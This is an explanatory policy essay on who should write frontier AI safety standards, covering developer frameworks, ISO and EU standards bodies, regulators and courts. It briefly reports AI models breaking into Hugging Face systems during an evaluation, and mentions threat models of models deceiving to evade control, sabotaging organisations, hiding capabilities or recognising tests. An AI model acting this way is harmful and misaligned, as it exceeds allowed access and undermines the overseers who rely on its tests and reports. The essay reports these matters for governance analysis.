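# Who should write frontier AI safety standards: developers, consensus bodies or regulators?

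## What is a safety standard, and who can write one?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that writes software for an office may also help someone break into a computer network. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of capabilities that could threaten public safety: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, hacking on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception.

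Engineers in other hazardous industries can look up written safety requirements. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and British law requires operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce a "safety case", a structured argument that the installation is safe. Frontier AI still lacks such standards, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. The candidates to write them are AI developers, standards bodies that work by consensus, and governments.

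### The text and what gives it effect

The word "standard" has a narrow meaning in trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Compliance with a standard is, by definition, voluntary. If compliance is mandatory, the treaty calls the document a "technical regulation". People confuse the two often enough that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) warns about it in a handbook.

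AI policy debates use the word "standard" more loosely. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses it to mean a detailed, agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems, whether or not a standards body has issued it. This broader sense covers three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of interested parties agrees on, following the published procedure of a recognised standards body. A regulator-set rule is a requirement that a public authority writes and can enforce by law.

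WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of terms used in standards work, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Engineers can estimate a risk, but measurement can't settle whether it is acceptable, because that depends on who bears it and what they get in return. Whoever writes a safety standard therefore decides how to measure a danger and how much of it other people should live with. Skill at measuring danger doesn't particularly qualify someone to make the second decision.

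A standard has no effect unless somebody tests the product against it and somebody acts when the product fails. Somebody may also certify the test result. Standards professionals call the checking "conformity assessment". In the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, its policy on how federal agencies use standards, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) includes laboratory tests, inspection, certification, and a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms as forms of conformity assessment. Relying only on the supplier's declaration, with no outside check before sale, is called self-certification.

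These jobs can go to different people. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) breaks five American proposals down into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Under OpenAI's 2023 approach, the company's own teams and a board shared with Microsoft did nearly everything, and outside testers helped probe the models. Under a proposal from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, Congress and federal agencies would write and enforce the rules, developers would have to demonstrate compliance, and independent auditors would monitor systems after release. Many combinations fall between these two, so wanting independent testing is not by itself a reason for governments to write the tests.

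### Where each author's authority comes from

A developer's authority comes from control of its own product, so it can make promises only about that product. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

A consensus body's authority comes from its procedure. OMB lists the elements: interested parties can take part, no single interest dominates, participants get notice and time to object, decisions can be appealed, and the result has general, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement.

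A regulator gets its authority from a legislature, which gives it power over everyone the law covers and can take that power back.

These categories sometimes overlap. Although the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency, companies are not legally required to follow its AI guidance.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Legislators or regulators can make a standard mandatory by naming it in a law. In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use consensus standards instead of government-written ones unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that writes its own must report why. The exception for impractical standards is broad, because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffective for the agency's purpose. European law has a less strict mechanism,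 the harmonised standard, which gives a company that follows it a legal presumption of compliance with the law behind it.

Also, if an agency has cited one edition of a standard and the committee publishes a better one, the legal requirement does not change until the agency acts. Many commenters on OMB's circular were content with a review every three to five years, which would be a very long time in frontier AI.

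Buyers and insurers can make a standard compulsory in practice without legislation. A defence ministry can refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet it, and an insurer can charge that developer more. Brundage adds investors' checks before large loans and conditions on importing restricted computing hardware. He would like several of these pressures at once, partly because a company would find it harder to capture all of them. However, he says it is not clear to him that cyber insurance, the obvious precedent, has been a great success.

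Courts can also give a text some force. When someone sues for negligence, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found a weaker effect. Compliance almost never decides a case, and non-compliance is rarely enough on its own. Their sample is fairly small, but their survey is probably the better guide to how courts will treat AI standards. These standards were written before engineers had the record of accidents that usually supports a standard, and Hurwitz and Lu expect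 courts to use them mainly as material for expert witnesses.

An industry also cannot protect itself from liability by agreeing on low standards. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that tugboats should have carried radio receivers to pick up storm warnings, regardless of industry custom. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI, arguing that a developer has a duty to act on safety logs and risk assessments if they are available.

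Judges are arguably a fourth author. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a wave of lawsuits over chatbots, including a father's wrongful death claim against Google, and suggests that rulings could set de facto standards before Congress does. But judges rule only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Cases can take years, and most viable claims settle without producing new law. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so damages deter least where the possible harm is largest. Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to play a part but conclude that it cannot replace regulation.

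### Principles and rules

Whoever writes a requirement also has to choose how specific to make it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because the policymaker decides in advance what drivers must do, and a camera can check whether they comply. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Each driver has to interpret it, and an official then has to judge case by case whether the driver complied.

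Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage firms to satisfy the letter while defeating the purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and can cover unforeseen situations, but they cost more to enforce and can leave it unclear who is responsible when things go wrong. Most regimes fall between the two and may shift over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, then moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island.

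The choice between principles and rules affects who writes the standard. When a statute sets only a principle, an agency, a standards committee or the company's own staff must still work out the details. Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier regulation begin mostly with principles, under close oversight, and become more rule-based as knowledge improves. They assume that developers know most about safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Their recommendation depends heavily on the last assumption, because if a regulator cannot tell a serious interpretation of "safe and secure" from a convenient one, a principle-based law in effect lets companies regulate themselves.

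### One requirement in three wordings

Take the requirement to test a model for dangerous cyber capability before release. None of the wordings below comes from a real document, though each follows the habits of its kind of author. A developer's framework might read:

> Before we release a model that is substantially more capable than our last one, we will assess whether it could carry out a severe cyberattack. If it could, we will hold the release until suitable safeguards are in place.

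A consensus standard might read:

> The organization shall evaluate the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Evaluators shall have the tools a capable attacker would have. They shall document their method and retain the results for five years.

A regulation might read:

> No developer may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until it has completed the tests in Schedule 2 and sent the results to the Authority. The Authority may prohibit release.

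The framework's strength is that it ties a bad result to a decision, but the company decides what "substantially", "severe" and "suitable" mean. The consensus wording specifies the testing more exactly but doesn't specify what a developer must do after a bad result. A developer could conform even if it found that its model can black out a city, filed the results and then released the model.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks tend to base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, while regulators tend to base theirs on the computing power (compute) used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. A developer can calculate its compute before training begins, whereas dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. However, compute is only a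 rough proxy for capability, which is itself only a rough proxy for risk.

Someone also has to write Schedule 2. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a release gate much like this one, relies on government AI safety institutes, NIST and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the technical details. A regulator may therefore issue a regulation containing tests that a committee wrote.

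All three wordings share a weakness. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's latent abilities with tools, prompts and further training. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation can get a reassuring result from a dangerous model. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues argued that developers have the advantage in elicitation because they know which techniques work on their own models, and that even standards bodies should therefore keep evaluation requirements fairly abstract for the time being. That argument weakens as outside testers gain skill and access.

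Suppose a company skips the test, and months later a criminal uses its model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a similar case. If only the company's own framework required the test, the company faces no penalty for skipping it, unless a legislature has made such frameworks enforceable. The victims can still sue, and the company may then have to disclose its documents. The National Law Review expects plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases over ChatGPT to demand internal safety evaluations and records of adversarial testing. A broken promise would look bad to a jury, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

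Under the consensus standard, a developer that never claimed to conform has breached no obligation, although the victims' expert witness can still cite the standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A developer that did claim conformity may lose a certificate and face claims from customers whose contracts required it. Under the regulation, the authority can fine the company or order the model off the market as soon as it discovers the missing test, even before any worm exists. Courts also often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

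### Four criteria for judging an author

Capture occurs when a rule or rule-maker is bent to serve one party, usually the regulated industry, in a way that harms the public. Having company engineers on a drafting committee does not prove capture, since they may be the only people who know how the models behave. Better evidence would be a requirement that the drafters dropped after companies objected, without recording a technical reason, or a threshold that its author raised just as a product approached it. The term is harder to apply to a developer's own framework, because the developer is both author and regulated party. The useful evidence in that case is whether the framework has ever constrained the company, for example by delaying a launch.

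Speed is how long it takes to write a standard and to revise it when the technology changes. The evidence is dates, which are most useful when compared with the number of model generations released in the meantime. Legislation usually takes longest to update, and a consensus process with many participants can also be slow. A developer can change its framework overnight, which is an advantage if it is responding to new knowledge about risk but a drawback if it is responding to a rival's release.

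Technical depth is how well a standard's writers understand the system and can specify tests that measure the risk. If two competent laboratories apply the same text to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, the text lacks depth, however long it is. It also matters whether the writers had access to frontier models while writing the standard, and whether models that passed the tests later did what the tests had ruled out.

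A standards writer has legitimacy if the people affected have reason to accept its right to decide, because of who took part and whom they can hold to account. Evidence includes membership lists, voting records, appeal procedures, fees and access to the finished text. Some public interest groups cannot take part if they cannot afford the fees, and Brundage complains that technical standards are often behind paywalls and that few people read them. Oversight by a higher authority helps, but a committee that answers to a ministry may still never have heard from anyone who would bear the risk. Consulting those people takes time. Under the WTO treaty's code of practice, standards bodies should allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, or less when urgent safety problems arise. They then have to read and answer the comments, and developers continue to release models in the meantime.

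## What do AI developers' own safety frameworks commit them to, and have the commitments held?

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then promises: if tests show a dangerous capability, the company will add safeguards before going further. Most of the twelve companies with a framework published it after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where developers promised governments to write one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use different terms, but their frameworks have roughly the same parts: a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard, a decision and some disclosure.

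### From threshold to disclosure

The company first describes a capability it would consider dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has four such thresholds. A model would cross one if it could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to design new ones. It would cross a third if it had enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation to sabotage it, and a fourth if it could automate research, above all AI research, so thoroughly that the other dangers would arrive much sooner.

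OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had "critical capability levels" in similar areas. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes, and its top threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one.

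Most of these definitions rest on words like "significantly" and "severe", but Anthropic has attached numbers to its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its previous best sustained pace and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally combine into a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

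Next the company tests the model. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified details such as how much compute testers should spend on elicitation and how wide a safety buffer to leave. In 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort of a likely attacker. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, so its staff had to argue from the available evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold, which can be difficult. When Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage despite that judgment.

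Developers must apply safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, and its 2025 text calls for development to halt until the company has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Meta promised not to release a model at its high level and to stop developing one at its critical level.

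The company's own leaders then decide whether all this is enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

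Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

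### Why developers might be good authors

A developer can test a model months before any outsider has access to it. The developer can also inspect the training process, switch off the safeguards and see what its own staff use the model for. This access matters most for dangers that arise before release, such as sabotage inside the company, which a rule tied to the date of sale would not cover.

Developers also learn things from running the tests that a committee would struggle to work out in advance. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. The company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The company can also act on these lessons quickly. It issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas a standard cited in law may go years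 without a review.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that developers can spread responsible practices by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and he has a stake in the conclusion. Still, the number of published frameworks went from one to twelve in a little over two years, which is roughly what we would expect if he is right. The governments at Seoul probably deserve some of the credit for that increase.

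A company that can revise its own safety framework can use that freedom to apply what it has learned or to excuse itself from its commitments. Outsiders often can't tell which it has done, and sometimes a single revision does both.

### How the promises changed

Some early failures were small. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic disclosed these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But it responded to the late tests partly by lengthening the interval between evaluations. The technical reason for that change may be good, but a regulated company could not normally resolve a missed deadline by extending it on its own authority.

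A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of thieves the company must be able to stop from stealing a model, and the revision removed sophisticated insiders from that list. Eight days later the company launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The timing suggests that Anthropic loosened the standard to suit its own launch. However, the company recorded a technical reason for the change. It said that people trying to make weapons were more likely to trick the public model than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of stealing it anyway. The reason is plausible, but nobody outside the company had to accept it before the change took effect.

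When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its own framework covers. Both companies have expert staff and full access to their models, so they probably disagree about which harms a framework should cover, and technical expertise doesn't settle that. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the document isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

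### What happens if a rival is less careful

The largest retreat came in February 2026. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. That promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Version 3.0 replaced it with two lists: measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and measures it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

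Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

This argument has some merit. A pause by one company protects the public only from that company's models, and a promise that a company expects to break under pressure gives false comfort. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up an untested promise. The argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the front than a year behind, and most developers probably believe the same of themselves. If they all act on that belief, each company's safeguards would depend on the least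 careful of its serious rivals.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon match the model are careful, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a reckless competitor is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances other than these two.

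The other companies also have escape clauses. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this clause to competitive pressure. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" has a comparable effect, because a model does not uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already enables.

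OpenAI stays bound by its commitments until it has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When the companies know little about their competitors' safeguards, as is usual, OpenAI is still bound but Anthropic mostly is not.

The July 2026 revision narrowed Anthropic's promises slightly further. Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the research threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But crossing it also triggers the promises of delay and the compulsory outside review, so a narrower definition can postpone both.

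### Two tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident connected with a model evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also described preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

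OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, gave Astra the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release, although OpenAI could have avoided the rating by raising the threshold. This is fairly good evidence that a framework can impose real burdens on the developer that wrote it. However, the framework did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

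On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei describes the company's latest measures as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic therefore showed restraint without a promise, which would not have guaranteed restraint anyway. But people outside the company have no text setting out when the pause should end or what would count as ending it too early.

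Some smaller commitments have held. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

These episodes come from two companies that publish a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compares companies across the industry by scoring the texts of all twelve frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped by how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. Each of the 780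 scores comes with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to gaps in scientific knowledge. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

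All twelve scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. This seems the most serious gap, because without a stated tolerance an outsider can check whether a company followed its procedure but not whether the procedure makes people safe enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" when describing major actions such as pausing development.

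The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Scoring also involves judgement, and a young field will naturally compare poorly with nuclear power. Anthropic's 34% is also for a version of its framework it has since replaced.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page document commits each company to technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor, and review by an independent committee of the board.

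Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu, it carries no penalties, and its only hint of enforcement is a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, appears in xAI's place.

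The accord addresses real weaknesses. SaferAI found that most companies were furthest behind their best peers on audit and board oversight, and a shared timetable weakens the excuse that nobody else is acting. But each company still writes the standards that its own auditor will presumably check. The auditors may arrive a month before those standards exist, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

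### Norms that a law can use later

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of these criticisms and still think the commitments worthwhile, because legislators rarely invent good safety practice themselves. If one company has published capability thresholds or hired outside testers, its rivals find it harder to tell a legislature that these steps are impossible. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Developers also spread practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. The Forum has published guidance on what frameworks should contain.

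A voluntary pledge can also take the place of a law. Amodei called the White House accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, does not think that frameworks are enough. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. Amodei now wants legislation on risk assessment, auditing, employee-level access for outside evaluators, and the pace of development.

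Even a law that borrows from developers' frameworks may leave out their most ambitious commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, and left the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy. A company that separates its commitments this way can still revise the more demanding ones at will.

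## How do consensus standards bodies work, and what have they produced for frontier AI?

Many organisations have to agree on the text of a consensus standard and on every later change, so no company can revise one on its own. The most important bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write their AI standards together, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC have published dozens of AI standards since 2017. Most define terms or describe how an organisation should manage AI, and the committees did not write the main ones on risk with frontier models in mind.

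### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. A company or charity that wants to take part joins its national body, usually for a fee, and can then sit on a "mirror committee", which agrees on the country's position at the international or European level.

Somebody proposes a new standard, and the national bodies decide whether to start work on it. A working group of experts then writes a draft. These experts speak for themselves or their employers rather than for their countries, and the group's convenor judges when they have reached consensus. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote. At ISO, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can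 comment through a national body, followed by a formal vote and ratification.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Someone therefore has to judge which interests are important. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes a hypothetical committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them object to a draft. The committee could still reach consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

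The group that does the writing can be very small. An officer on one national AI committee estimates that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, work on a standard published today would have begun about two years before ChatGPT was released. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average to four years. Revision is also slow. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025).

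### What ISO standards and company frameworks each lack

Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared ISO's risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta as they stood in 2025. The comparison mainly used ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

The standards set out a full process for managing risk. An organisation decides who is responsible, gives them resources and sets criteria for what level of risk matters. It then looks for risks from every source, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, compares the estimates with its criteria, applies safeguards and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

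Company frameworks skip some of these steps. Most start from a fixed list of dangers and include little about how the company would discover new ones. They also tend to choose safeguards based on test results without estimating the probability or severity of harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Company frameworks usually define a threshold by describing a frightening scenario in words, so a reader can't tell whether a "High" rating for biology means the same level of risk as a "High" rating for cybersecurity.

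The frameworks include other practices that the ISO standards mostly lack. Some developers run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous capability and evaluate the model more deeply only if they find them. Some give the model the extra tools that its users are likely to add. The frameworks also cover stress tests by outsiders, reports of serious incidents, filters against misuse and staged release. ISO 31000 doesn't prescribe particular techniques. Separate standards describe methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through the failures that could cause it, but few people have tried these methods on frontier AI.

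Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two. This seems right, although the ISO half would contribute less than the aviation example suggests. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure likelihood, but the standard sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A developer could follow every step and still choose a very high limit. The main benefit of the ISO steps would probably be that developers had to write down their estimates, which others could then dispute.

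The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO's standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company's objectives include profit, so the first definition allows the company to weigh a danger to the public against a commercial opportunity. This difference helped delay the European standards.

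### The EU's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and the courts. It requires, for example, that the remaining risk be "acceptable", but it leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard after checking it, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow it are then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so it matters a great deal how demanding the standards are.

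CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the European Commission asked it for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and wanted them finished in 2025. The request covers high-risk systems, while general-purpose models fall under a separate part of the AI Act that relies for now on a code of practice. JTC 21's work is the largest consensus project in AI, but it will affect a frontier model mainly when someone builds the model into a high-risk product such as a hiring tool.

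Part of the delay came from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard for quality management. Other experts objected that it deals with organisations, whereas the AI Act deals with products, and the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The European Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable. It explained in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act uses it to mean risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

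Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspect, without offering direct evidence, that the companies deliberately delayed the work because they would rather settle matters at ISO. The task was also new. Earlier harmonised standards covered things like how easily a toy catches fire, while JTC 21 has to write technical requirements that protect people from discrimination. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

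The committee missed its 2025 target. In a written reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that it was concerned about the delay and had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

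In 2026, the EU then adopted a regulation that delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and others to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives the EU more time. Other new technology laws have also had to wait for standards. The Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024, but its first standard appeared only on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

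### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages. It found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
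| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

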